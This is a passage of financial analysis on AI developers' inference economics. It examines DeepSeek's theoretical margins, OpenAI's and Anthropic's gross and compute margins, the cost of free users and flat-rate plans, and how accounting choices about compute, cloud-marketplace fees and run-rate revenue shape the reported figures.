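Later reports suggest that DeepSeek fell short of breaking even. ThePrint calculated at the time that its theoretical revenue was just over $200m a year. But The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reports revenue of $70.7m for the first seven months of 2026, about ten times the total for all of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of roughly $7m. That is about 3.4% of the theoretical $205m, a realisation rate less than a quarter of what DeepSeek needed to break even.

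This test is rough because it treats one day in February as typical of the year. R1 had come out only five weeks earlier, so traffic may have been unusually heavy. But for $7m to be 15.5% of what the year's traffic was worth at R1's prices, the average day's traffic would have to be worth about $125,000, or 78% less than on the day DeepSeek chose. The calculation also assumes that prices and costs per token stayed the same all year, which is unlikely, and the revenue figure comes from two unnamed people. DeepSeek probably lost money on inference in 2025, but the evidence doesn't prove it.

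### If everyone had to pay

The Advisor Perspectives column *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) treats the 545% as hypothetical, while acknowledging that DeepSeek stated the caveats itself. "Hypothetical" is a fair description of the revenue. DeepSeek could not have collected $562,027 a day by charging for its app, because many of its free users would have left.

But the cost of serving them would also have disappeared. If half the tokens were free and only a tenth of that use continued once DeepSeek charged R1's prices, traffic would fall to 55% of its former level. List-price revenue would fall to about $309,000 a day and, if costs fell in proportion, daily costs would fall to about $48,000. The margin would still be 84.5%, but daily profit would fall from $475,000 to $261,000.

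In practice, costs would fall by somewhat less, because DeepSeek's system depends on very large batches and losing almost half the traffic could raise the cost of each remaining token. DeepSeek could therefore earn a margin of roughly 84.5% on tokens sold at R1's list price, but the $562,027 is a poor estimate of how much money it could make.

### The invented company's two rates

The invented company served tokens worth $10.0bn at list price, spent $3.0bn on serving them and collected $5.0bn. Its realisation rate is 50% and its break-even rate is 30%, so its margin falls from the theoretical 70% to 40%:

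1 − 30% ÷ 50% = 40%

Free users account for 30% of the tokens. If their tokens have the same average list price as paying customers' tokens, the paying customers' tokens were worth $7.0bn at list prices, and the company collected 71% of that. Free use therefore accounts for $3.0bn of the gap between list-price revenue and money collected, and discounts and flat-rate plans account for the other $2.0bn.

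Neither rate means much without the other. If the company doubled its list prices but gave every customer a discount that kept their bills the same, the realisation rate would fall to 25% and the break-even rate to 15%, but the margin would still be 40%. A low realisation rate can mean that a developer gives a lot away, or only that hardly any customers pay its list prices.

DeepSeek's break-even rate of 15.5% is about half the invented company's, so DeepSeek could give away far more of its output before losing money, as long as its list prices did not fall.

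### DeepSeek's prices and finances since

Those prices have changed a lot. *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reported that DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4 models permanent in May 2026, then in June announced a surcharge for busy hours. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reported much larger increases in August. The peak price per million output tokens rose from $0.87 to $3.96 for V4-Pro and from $0.28 to $1.32 for the smaller V4-Flash, with off-peak prices at half those levels. According to 凤凰网, V4-Flash's peak prices rose fivefold for cached input, 4.5-fold for output and threefold for new input. The rise in the cached price affects coding agents most, because they reread a long history at every step.

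DeepSeek's "list price" is ambiguous because peak and off-peak rates differ. TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026) reports that peak prices apply for seven hours a day, Beijing time: three in the morning, starting at 9, and four in the afternoon, starting at 2. 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek再次调价* (2026) adds that weekends have been off-peak all day since 23 August, which leaves 35 peak hours in a 168-hour week. If customers spread their use evenly across the week, they would pay about 60% of the peak price on average. Multiplying V4-Pro's output by $3.96 would price every token at the highest rate, as DeepSeek did in its 2025 calculation.

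张's *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资* reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors the increases had not driven customers away. Liang was raising money at the time, so he had an interest in saying this. Revenue does seem to have grown quickly. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* puts the run-rate at $1bn, up from less than $500m a few months earlier. That is about $83m a month, more than DeepSeek collected in the first seven months of 2026 combined.

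DeepSeek has not published another day of traffic data like the one from 2025. The best substitute is the leaked accounts for January to July 2026, before the August increases. They show a gross margin of 82.9% on API sales, close to the theoretical 84.5% of the year before, although the models and prices were different. The company's overall gross margin was only 44.6%, and it made a net loss of 715m yuan, or about $106m. DeepSeek has hired a bank to prepare a Shanghai listing, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026), so audited figures may follow.

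The free chatbot is the most likely reason for the gap between the two gross margins. It carries no advertising and earns nothing, as 张 reported, so nearly all the revenue comes from the API. On revenue of 475m yuan, the two margins imply that DeepSeek spent about 81m yuan on serving API customers and about 182m yuan on delivering everything else. If most of the 182m went on the chatbot, DeepSeek spent roughly twice as much on serving its free users as on serving API customers.

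## Who pays for free users and heavy subscribers

The invented company's 40% margin includes the cost of every token it served. Free users account for 30% of those tokens, so they account for $0.9bn of the $3.0bn serving cost, if a free token costs as much to serve as a paid one. Leaving them out lowers the cost to $2.1bn, while revenue stays at $5.0bn:

1 − $2.1bn ÷ $5.0bn = 58%

The company earns a margin of 58% on paying customers, and 40% after also paying for the chips that serve free users. The gap of 18 percentage points is the cost of free users divided by revenue.

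### OpenAI's 70% and its 33%

OpenAI's compute margin, like the 58% figure, excludes free users. The Information reported that it rose from roughly 35% in January 2024 to about 52% at the end of that year and about 70% in October 2025. The figures came from one unnamed person, and OpenAI told Bloomberg it had not released them, according to Bergen. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* attributed the rise to cheaper rented computing, more efficient models and a more expensive subscription tier.

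*Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts* (Muppidi, 2026) puts OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 at 33%, down from 40% in 2024 and well below the 46% the company had forecast. OpenAI spent $8.4bn on inference that year, $4.5bn of it on paying users and $3.9bn on free ones. Subtracting only the spending on paying users from revenue of $13.1bn leaves a margin of about 66%, and subtracting the spending on free users as well lowers it to about 36%.

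| Step | Change in points | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Compute margin in October 2025 | | 70% |
| Whole year instead of one month | −4 | 66% |
| Free users' inference, $3.9bn | −30 | 36% |
| Other costs, about $0.4bn | −3 | 33% |

The first adjustment is for timing. October's 70% margin came near the end of a steep rise, so the average for the year must be lower. If the margin climbed steadily from 52% to 70% by October and then stayed there, while monthly revenue grew from about $0.5bn to $1.7bn, the average for the year would be about 65%, very close to the 66% implied by the $4.5bn.

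Free use explains most of the rest. The remaining $0.4bn could include customer support, payment fees or networking equipment. It is too small to include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which would be about $2.6bn at the reported rate of 20%. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* calls the 33% an "adjusted" gross margin, so OpenAI probably left out some costs that an auditor would include.

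*An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), another PitchBook note, gives a lower estimate of about $2.9bn for the cost of free use, but doesn't show how it was calculated. It also describes 910 million people as nonpaying, although that is the total number of weekly users. At $2.9bn, free use would explain 22 percentage points of the gap and leave 11 for other costs. The $3.9bn figure is better evidence because it comes from OpenAI's own financial forecasts.

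The cost of serving free users can change which company has the higher margin. Anthropic expected a compute margin of 53% by the end of 2025, below OpenAI's 70%, but it expected a gross margin of 40% for the year, compared with OpenAI's 33%. This is probably because Anthropic spends much less of its revenue on free users.

OpenAI had forecast that inference would cost $6.6bn. Muppidi attributes the overrun mainly to unexpected demand, which forced the company to rent servers at short notice and higher rates. Reasoning models, image generation and the video generator Sora added to the computing load. Sora was probably a small part of it, since Sevilla and colleagues estimate that its second version cost roughly $250m, or 3% of actual inference spending.

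### Where the figures conflict

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 are harder to reconcile with the evidence above. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron published figures from them in June 2026, and writes in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) that the Financial Times verified them. Revenue was $13.07bn and cost of revenue (the cost of delivering the product) was $7.5bn, which gives a gross margin of 43%, ten percentage points above the one Muppidi reported.

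The $7.5bn is also less than the $8.4bn of inference. If both figures are right, OpenAI must have recorded at least $0.9bn of inference under another heading, most likely sales and marketing, which came to $5.73bn. Sevilla and colleagues had already inferred that the $2bn OpenAI reportedly spent on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025 included inference for free users, because an earlier report had put the total for all of 2024 at only $300m. The audited accounts strengthen their case, because they put 2024 sales and marketing spending at $1.11bn.

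OpenAI probably recorded only part of its $3.9bn of free use as marketing. If it had recorded all of it that way, cost of revenue would consist of $4.5bn for paying users, $2.6bn for Microsoft's share and $0.4bn of other costs, which does add up to exactly $7.5bn. But Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* lists only $527m of payments to Microsoft under sales and marketing. Other suppliers would therefore have had to provide the remaining $3.4bn of computing for free users, and more than half of OpenAI's inference overall, in a year when about half of OpenAI's total spending went to Microsoft.

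On the audited figures, the gross margin rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, whereas Muppidi reported a fall from 40% to 33%. Moving the cost of serving free users from cost of revenue to marketing would explain the rise. Marketing expenses grew fivefold in 2025 while revenue grew three and a half times, but they could have grown for other reasons.

Zitron's own earlier figures are the hardest to reconcile with the accounts Zitron later published. In November 2025, Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* gave much higher numbers for OpenAI's inference spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Zitron concluded that this spending consumed all of OpenAI's reported revenue, as The Decoder noted. If that had been true for all of 2025, inference on Azure would have cost at least $13bn. But in the accounts published seven months later, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for cost of revenue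 and marketing total $6.6bn.

Late payment can't explain the difference, because Zitron says the November figures list each cost in the quarter it arose. Researchers also run models, for example to test them, so Azure may have counted some research work as inference. OpenAI would have recorded that work under research, for which it paid Microsoft $10.59bn. This is only a guess, and it would require much of the research bill to be inference. The audited figures deserve more weight.

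### Margins in 2026

OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, according to a document for shareholders reported by 龙 (2026) in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. Revenue was $5.7bn and cost of revenue $3.5bn. The margin was up from 33% a year earlier but, if the definitions match, below the audited 43% for 2025 as a whole. Rolfes had used 33% for the first quarter of 2026, apparently by carrying over the 2025 figure.

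Muppidi reported that OpenAI expected to spend $14.1bn on inference in 2026, with 66% of it on paying users. That leaves about $4.8bn for free users, more than in 2025 but a smaller share of the total. The forecast is probably too low, because cost of revenue was already running at $14bn a year in the first quarter and sales have grown quickly since. Sacra's *OpenAI* gives revenue of $6.7bn for the second quarter, and revenue grew by about half in the third.

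### Delivery, marketing or research

A developer can record the cost of free users in any of three places. The choice affects its gross margin but not its operating profit. On Muppidi's figures, moving OpenAI's $3.9bn of free-user costs out of the cost of delivery would raise its 2025 gross margin from 33% to 63%.

The case for treating free use as a cost of delivery is that free users receive the same kind of product from the same chips, and the cost rises with every question they ask. The case is stronger when a company shows advertisements to its free users, because answering their questions is then part of how it earns advertising revenue. If it left the cost of those users in marketing, its gross margin would include the advertising income but not the cost of earning it.

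The argument for counting the cost of free use as marketing is that free use recruits paying customers. In a Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's accounts for the first half of 2025, the user simonw, who had seen few advertisements for ChatGPT, asked what the $2bn of sales and marketing could be. bfirsh replied that companies usually record free usage under sales and marketing because it is effectively a cost of acquiring a customer. Sevilla and colleagues also describe free use as OpenAI's main way of advertising its products.

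Free use also produces data about what people ask and which answers they like. This data can help a developer improve its models, which is the argument for counting some of the cost of free use as research. It is the weakest of the three arguments, because the developer would have to generate the same answers even if it discarded the data. At most, it justifies counting a small part of the cost this way.

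### Free use as a way to win subscribers

At the time of Muppidi's report, only about 5% of ChatGPT's 910 million weekly users, or roughly 45 million people, were paying. The other 865 million cost $3.9bn to serve in 2025, about $4.50 each for the year, or 38 cents a month. Free access is cheaper per person than most forms of marketing, but most free users never buy anything.

Rolfes puts cancellations at 41% a year, so OpenAI has to win about 19 million subscribers a year to keep the same number. If free use brought in all 19 million and nobody else, it cost OpenAI about $209 for each one. A subscriber on the $20 Plus plan pays $240 a year, of which about $157 remains after inference costs at the 66% compute margin. At that cancellation rate, the average subscriber stays for about 2.4 years and brings in roughly $385 after inference costs.

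On these rough figures, free use pays for itself as marketing. The $209 cost of winning a subscriber is also too high, because free use presumably brought in some of the growth in subscribers too. But the result depends on the plan's price. For ChatGPT Go, at $8 a month, the same calculation gives only about $154 over the life of a subscription, less than it cost to win the subscriber.

The calculation also attributes every new subscriber to free use, although many people would have paid after a short trial. A month's trial costs OpenAI about 40 cents. Someone who has used the free version for three years without subscribing has cost it far more and is unlikely to start. It therefore makes sense to count the early months of free use as marketing, but much less sense to count the later years that way.

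OpenAI expects free use to become a minor cost. By 2030, it expects 94% of its roughly $85bn inference bill to go on paying users, leaving about $5.1bn for everyone else. It is aiming for 2.75 billion weekly users by then, according to The Decoder. If most of them still paid nothing, OpenAI would have to serve each free user for about $2 a year, less than half the 2025 figure.

### Whether advertising can cover the cost

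OpenAI needs to earn only four or five dollars a year in advertising from a free user to break even on that user's inference. Rolfes reports that ChatGPT's advertisements were earning an annualised $100m within about six weeks of their launch. The rate reached $1bn by the end of August, when OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) presented advertising as a way to keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports OpenAI's finance chief as saying that the rate was $2bn before the holiday season and $3bn after Cyber Monday on 30 November.

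These are run rates, so OpenAI will collect much less in 2026. If revenue rose in a straight line between the reported dates and the Cyber Monday rate lasted through December, the total for the year would be about $0.9bn. That is less than a fifth of the $4.8bn forecast cost of inference for free users, and little more than a third of the $2.5bn in advertising revenue that, according to Rolfes, OpenAI had projected.

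A full year of advertising would cover about 42% of the $4.8bn at the pre-holiday rate and about 63% at the Cyber Monday rate. The lower rate is more reliable because advertisers spend unusually heavily around Cyber Monday. Both percentages overstate the coverage, because advertising has its own costs, such as sales staff, and some of the revenue comes from a cheap subscription that also carries advertisements. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November, according to Sacra, so free use has probably cost more than the forecast.

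Advertisers may not keep increasing their spending either. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that several advertising agencies had complained of poor results days before OpenAI announced the $1bn milestone. Still, the business grew from nothing to a $2bn rate in under ten months. Advertising fell far short of covering the inference cost of free users in 2026, but it would cover that cost if it slightly more than doubled again, which could happen in 2027.

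### Light users and heavy users

Like free users, some subscribers use more computing than they pay for. On a flat-rate plan, light users subsidise heavy ones. If 100 people each pay $20 a month, and light users cost $5 a month to serve and heavy users $100, the subscriptions cover the cost of serving everyone only if there are at most 15 heavy users.

| Heavy users per 100 subscribers | Revenue | Compute cost | Margin |
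|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2,000 | $975 | 51% |
| 10 | $2,000 | $1,450 | 28% |
| 20 | $2,000 | $2,400 | −20% |

The plan goes from a good margin to a loss when 15 of the 100 subscribers change their habits. Raising the price may not help much, because light users have the most reason to cancel and heavy users would still get a bargain.

Coding agents upset the balance because they remove a limit on use. Someone chatting with a model has to read each answer and type the next question. An agent can work for hours without anyone watching, and a programmer can run several at once. SemiAnalysis' measurements imply that an average coding session costs 65 cents. At that rate, one session each working day would cost about $14 a month, and five a day about $72. Those figures are for a Chinese open model on fully used chips, so OpenAI's costs could be quite different, but they show how much the cost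 of serving two subscribers on the same plan can differ.

The average subscriber is still cheap to serve. OpenAI's $4.5bn of inference for paying users in 2025 comes to about $8 a month for each of the 45 million people paying at the end of the year. The true average was somewhat higher, because there were fewer subscribers earlier in the year, though the $4.5bn also includes API customers. An average of around $8 is well below a $20 monthly fee. Rolfes's estimate of $78 to $89 a month for each of 55 million paying subscribers is much higher because it divides nearly all of OpenAI's costs, including research and free users, by the number of subscribers. On that basis, Rolfes concluded that only the $200 Pro plan and Enterprise contracts cover their costs.

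### Thousands of dollars on a $200 plan

Critics of flat-rate plans often claim that a subscriber paying $200 a month can use thousands of dollars of compute. The usual reply is that this values the compute at list price instead of what it costs the provider. A rough calculation shows how far each claim is right.

Sacra lists OpenAI's October 2026 prices for GPT-6.1 Sol as $2 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same average coding session, which uses 74 million mostly cached tokens, costs about $11. A programmer who runs ten sessions a day would run 220 in a month of 22 working days.

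| How the month's use is valued | Amount |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol list prices | $2,400 |
| Open model's cost, chips fully used | $143 |
| Open model's cost, chips half used | $286 |
| Subscription fee | $200 |

The "thousands of dollars" is therefore realistic as a list-price value, and the reply is correct that the computing costs far less. But the $200 fee is only about 8% of the list-price value, so the developer still loses money on this subscriber if its costs are more than 8% of list price. One of the table's two cost estimates is above 8% and the other is below it. Martin Alderson estimates that Anthropic's costs are 10% of list price. At that rate, the company would lose $300 a month on a subscriber who used $5,000 worth of tokens on a $200 plan, far less than the $4,800 gap between the list price and the fee.

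The list price is a better measure of the loss when chips are scarce. If a developer has to turn away a metered customer to serve a heavy subscriber, it loses what the metered customer would have paid. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2025, when it had to rent extra servers at higher rates to meet demand. When chips would otherwise be idle, serving the same subscriber costs the developer very little.

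Few subscribers use close to 220 sessions a month, so total losses on the heaviest users can be small compared with the fees from everyone else, even if the loss on each is large. Nobody outside the developers knows how usage is distributed among subscribers, so outsiders can't tell whether a $200 plan makes money overall.

### Usage limits and separate metering

Developers protect themselves first by limiting use, which caps the cost of the heaviest subscribers without changing the advertised price. Muppidi reports that OpenAI let people try computationally demanding new features freely, including the image generation that became popular for Studio Ghibli-style pictures, and introduced limits only later. That helped attract users but added to the 2025 inference bill.

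A developer can also adjust how quickly each model uses up the allowance. In November 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had been undercounting most subscribers' use of its new GPT-6.2 models. After correcting the count, it told them they would reach their limits 40% faster on Astra, the larger model, and 25% faster on Sol, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. If "40% faster" means that each task uses 40% more of the allowance, a subscriber can do about 71% as much work on Astra as before. For somebody who always reaches the limit, that is equivalent to a 40% rise in the price per task, although the monthly fee stays the same.

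Splitting a plan into tiers lets a company charge heavy users more without driving away light users. OpenAI now sells its Pro plan at $100, $200 and $500 a month, with more usage included at each higher price. According to Sacra, Premium business seats cost $100 to $125 a month, about five times as much as Standard seats.

OpenAI has also moved part of its subscription business to usage-based pricing. Each seat on its business plans includes a usage allowance, and customers buy credits for anything beyond it. If a company's programmers start running agents all day, the company pays more without adding seats, so OpenAI's revenue rises with its costs. Light users still subsidise moderately heavy ones, but only within the allowance covered by the flat fee.

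A subscriber who reaches a usage limit and buys credits brings in more revenue, while one who waits for the limit to reset only saves the developer some computing. Both raise the margin, but only credit purchases help to pay for research. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50bn at the end of November, almost unchanged from two months earlier, though the company had corrected the GPT-6.2 allowances only days before.

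## How company accounts sort computing costs and revenue

The invented company's margins of 40% and 58% both depend on its $3.0bn cost of serving users. A real developer's accountants have to decide how much of the bill for its whole fleet of chips to count as that cost, because the fleet has many uses. The same chip may serve customers at noon, run a researcher's experiment in the evening and help train the next model overnight. Employees also use the models, and the developer keeps some chips in reserve for breakdowns and surges in demand.

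### Splitting the cost of one fleet

The hypothetical company's fleet costs $5.0bn a year, with $3.0bn for serving and $2.0bn for research. Suppose serving users takes up 48% of the fleet's capacity on average and 80% in the busiest hour. Research, including training, takes up 32% on average, mostly at night, and the other 20% is idle. Electricity for the chips in use accounts for $0.5bn of the $5.0bn.

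The simplest method splits the cost by hours used. Serving users takes up 48 of every 80 busy hours, or 60%, so its share of the cost is $3.0bn. DeepSeek did something similar in 2025, when its inference costs included only the nodes serving users at the time.

The company could instead split the cost by the capacity it reserves for peak demand. Serving needs 80% of the fleet in the busiest hour, so the company would assign $4.0bn of the cost to serving. It would charge research only for the other 20% of chips, which researchers can rely on all day.

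Marginal cost is what the company would save if it stopped serving users tomorrow. It would still own the chips, so it would save only the users' share of the electricity, about $0.3bn.

| Method | Cost of serving | Cost of research | Margin on $5.0bn revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours used | $3.0bn | $2.0bn | 40% |
| Peak capacity reserved | $4.0bn | $1.0bn | 20% |
| Marginal cost | $0.3bn | $4.7bn | 94% |

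The company spends the same $5.0bn in each case, so its operating profit doesn't change. The most reasonable split depends on why it bought the chips. If it bought them mainly to cover the busiest hour, and researchers only use them when they would otherwise be idle, splitting by peak capacity is fairer. If researchers need a fixed amount of computing and don't mind when they get it, splitting by hours works well.

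Marginal cost helps a company decide whether to take on one more customer at a quiet time of day. It is a poor guide to whether the business can pay for its hardware, because it excludes the cost of chips the company has already bought. Over several years the company could buy fewer chips, so marginal cost would include more of its chip spending and rise towards the full cost.

### Inference that no customer buys

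Developers use some inference internally. They run their models to test them, and much of modern training consists of having a model write answers, scoring them and adjusting the model to favour the better ones. The chips do the same kind of work for these tasks as for customers. A developer that counted all inference as a cost of serving customers would therefore understate its margin on them.

Employees' own use of AI can also be large. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The heavy subscriber in the previous section, who ran ten coding sessions a day, used that much in a month. At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use $528,000 of AI in a year of 220 working days, and a thousand researchers would use $528m.

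The computing costs OpenAI much less than list price. If its costs were 10% of list price, which is Martin Alderson's estimate for Anthropic, the thousand researchers' use would cost it about $53m. Average use may be higher than the median, because a few people running many agents can use far more than everybody else. Use is also likely to grow as the agents get better. OpenAI estimated that in October the agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March.

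A researcher's use of the model is a research cost, but other employees' use is harder to classify. The computing is a cost of delivering the product when support staff use the model to answer customers' complaints, and a marketing cost when the sales team uses it to write to potential buyers. Few outsiders could check how a company had divided these costs.

### Anthropic's single line for compute

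The accounts in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October and amended on 2 November, combine the costs of serving and research in a single "compute and infrastructure" expense. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile based largely on the filing, warns that comparing this expense with revenue "does not establish a gross margin". Investors had expected the filing to show how Anthropic classifies its computing costs, and the newsletter Augment Pulse had listed the cost of revenue, and compute's place in it, among the questions that only the filing would answer.

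The company's quarterly results for 2026 look like this:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| All other operating costs | $3.0bn | $5.0bn | $7.7bn |
| Operating result | −$1.7bn | $1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
| Margin after all compute | 28% | 52% | 42% |

The compute figures for the first two quarters are derived. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the half-year total, and Sacra puts second-quarter revenue at 2.08 times compute, which is enough to split the total by quarter.

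The bottom row subtracts all of Anthropic's computing costs from revenue, including the cost of training future models. If the compute line contains all of the serving cost, Anthropic's margin after paying only for the computing that served customers must be higher than the 52% and 42% in that row.

However, the gross margin could be lower than these figures, because they leave out customer support, payment fees and any other delivery costs that Anthropic records elsewhere. They also leave out the cloud companies' cut of sales made through their platforms.

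Even so, the 52% casts doubt on an earlier outside estimate. PitchBook (2026) used data on Anthropic's computing to put the company's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. For that to be right, delivery costs other than compute would have to take at least 8% of revenue, and more if some of the compute did not go to customers.

### Where the real margin might lie

Downing reports that less than a third of the first half's compute bill went to serving customers, which allows a much tighter estimate of the margin. A third of $8.945bn is about $3.0bn, and subtracting that from revenue of $16.3bn leaves a margin of at least 82%. Counting the whole bill as a cost of serving customers would give 45%, and nearly all of the difference is spending on research.

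The third quarter is harder to judge because Anthropic spent $5.0bn on compute rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Assuming a third of the remaining $4.9bn still went to serving customers, Anthropic's margin after the cost of compute for customers was about 61% if it needed all the short-notice compute for customers too, and about 90% if it needed that compute for research.

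Anthropic could move work between the cheap and expensive chips, so which chips ran a customer's request matters less than which chips Anthropic could have avoided renting. If customer demand grew faster than it had planned for, the extra rent is a cost of serving customers, even if researchers used the rented chips. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, attributed the short-term spending to higher demand for hardware than Anthropic had expected, but that demand could have come from customers, researchers or both.

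Palazzolo's article in The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, has a much higher figure in its headline than any operating margin Anthropic has reported. Exactly what the 85% measures cannot be established, but it is most likely the margin after the cost of the compute used to serve customers. On first-half revenue, that would imply a serving cost of about $2.4bn, or 27% of the compute bill, which fits Downing's "less than a third". This match doesn't prove the definition, and the figure might cover a different period or only some customers. It should not be compared with OpenAI's 2025 gross margin of 43%, which also subtracts other delivery costs.

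Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company's filing also omits token volumes and revenue and cost per token. Outsiders therefore can't test Anthropic's margin by multiplying tokens by cost, as they could with DeepSeek's. Strauss and O'Reilly want the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require these figures. The SEC already requires oil and gas producers to report how much they produce, their average price and their average cost per barrel. AI developers would first need a common definition of a token.

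### Leased chips and the operating line

Anthropic's move from buying cloud services to leasing chips directly will change its accounts even if its costs stay the same. It records a cloud service as an expense when the capacity becomes available, but, as Strauss and O'Reilly explain, it treats the leases more like equipment purchases and spreads their cost over time.

US accounting rules treat a lease that closely resembles a purchase as a finance lease, and split its cost into depreciation and interest. Only the depreciation reduces operating profit. Suppose a year's use of some chips costs $100 under either a cloud contract or a finance lease, and $15 of the lease cost is interest. The cloud contract would reduce operating profit by $100, and the finance lease by only $85.

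If Anthropic's new leases are of this type, its operating margin will rise somewhat as they replace cloud contracts, even though its underlying profitability won't have improved. Anyone comparing its 2026 operating results with those of later years will then have to include the lease interest in the cost of compute.

### Developers that report a gross margin

OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai separate the cost of revenue from research in their accounts, while Anthropic does not. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, count the computing used for training as research spending.

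In their listing prospectuses, Z.ai reported a gross margin of about 56% for 2024 and MiniMax about 12%. Z.ai earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, so the customers paid for the chips. MiniMax earned most of its revenue from consumer apps and paid for the computing itself. A developer can therefore have a high gross margin because it sells little inference, not because it runs its models more cheaply.

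| 2024 | Revenue | Gross margin | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 312m yuan | 56% | 2.2bn yuan |
| MiniMax | $30.5m | 12% | $189m |

Research spending was about seven times revenue at Z.ai and six times at MiniMax, so both made heavy losses. Both companies were tiny compared with Anthropic, and their accounts are old for such a fast-growing industry. The accounts are therefore more useful as examples of how to present costs than as a guide to what frontier developers earn.

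### Sales through cloud companies

Revenue figures need to be read as carefully as cost figures. Many businesses buy Anthropic's models through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a share of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and serving the customer costs Anthropic $40. Anthropic has $40 left whether it reports the whole $100 as revenue (gross reporting) or only the $80 it receives (net reporting).

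| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Serving cost | $40 | $40 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 50% |
| Partner's fee, recorded as marketing | $20 | none |
| Profit after the fee | $40 | $40 |
| Margin after the fee | 40% | 50% |

Gross reporting raises the gross margin only because the fee is counted separately, as a marketing expense. Once the fee is deducted, gross reporting gives a lower margin than net reporting, because the same $40 profit is divided by a larger revenue figure. If a company reported the full $100 as revenue but counted the fee as a delivery cost, its gross margin would be 40%. The same sale can therefore produce a gross margin of 40%, 50% or 60%, depending on how the company reports the revenue and the fee.

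Anthropic reports sales through cloud companies gross, counting the full price as revenue and the cloud companies' share as a sales and marketing expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Under US accounting rules, the method depends on who is making the sale. A company that controls the service before the customer gets it is the "principal" and reports the full price, while a company that only arranges the sale is an "agent" and reports its commission. Anthropic regards itself as the main provider and the cloud companies as distributors. Futurum Group expected the SEC and large investors to examine this treatment closely.

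*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8bn. Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays the cloud companies. If their fee were 20%, as in the example, net reporting would lower its first-half revenue from $16.3bn to $14.7bn and its margin after all compute from 45% to 39%. Its operating loss would still be $693m.

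Gross reporting affects comparisons between developers, although it doesn't create profit. An investor who values two developers at the same multiple of revenue will pay more for the one that reports gross, even if both keep the same amount of money. A fair comparison requires putting both companies on the same basis, which outsiders can't do precisely until Anthropic publishes the fees.

### Run-rate and earned revenue

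Run-rate revenue can exaggerate a company's size by much more than gross reporting does. It is the revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. At the end of 2025 Anthropic's run-rate was about $9bn, but its revenue for the year was $4.6bn, according to Sacra.

Both numbers can be right, because Anthropic was growing quickly. Its revenue was about $1.2bn in the first half of 2025, $1.4bn in the third quarter and $2.0bn in the fourth. A run-rate of $9bn implies revenue of $750m in the latest month, a little above the fourth quarter's monthly average of $680m.

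For a company growing at a steady monthly rate *g*, the gap follows from the growth rate alone:

run-rate ÷ last 12 months' revenue = 12 ÷ (1 + 1/(1+g) + 1/(1+g)² + … + 1/(1+g)¹¹)

With no growth, the ratio of year-end run-rate to the year's revenue is 1. At 16% growth a month it is about 2, close to Anthropic's ratio for 2025. Anthropic's run-rate was $4bn in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Reaching $9bn by the end of December required growth of about 18% a month. The ratio therefore reflects a company's growth rate more than its honesty.

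Comparing a revenue run-rate with costs from an earlier period can be misleading, because a fair comparison uses revenue and costs from the same months. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $4.4bn on compute, or $5.8bn annualised. Against a run-rate of $9bn, that gives an apparent margin of 35%. But Anthropic's revenue in those nine months was only $2.5bn, far less than it spent on compute.

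A run-rate also assumes that customers will keep buying the same amount at the same price. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate reached $80bn at the end of October 2026, but 79% of its revenue in the first nine months came from consumption-based charges. Lorica notes that many large customers can cut their spending without waiting for a contract to end. At the end of September, Anthropic had only $13.8bn of contracted revenue still to come.

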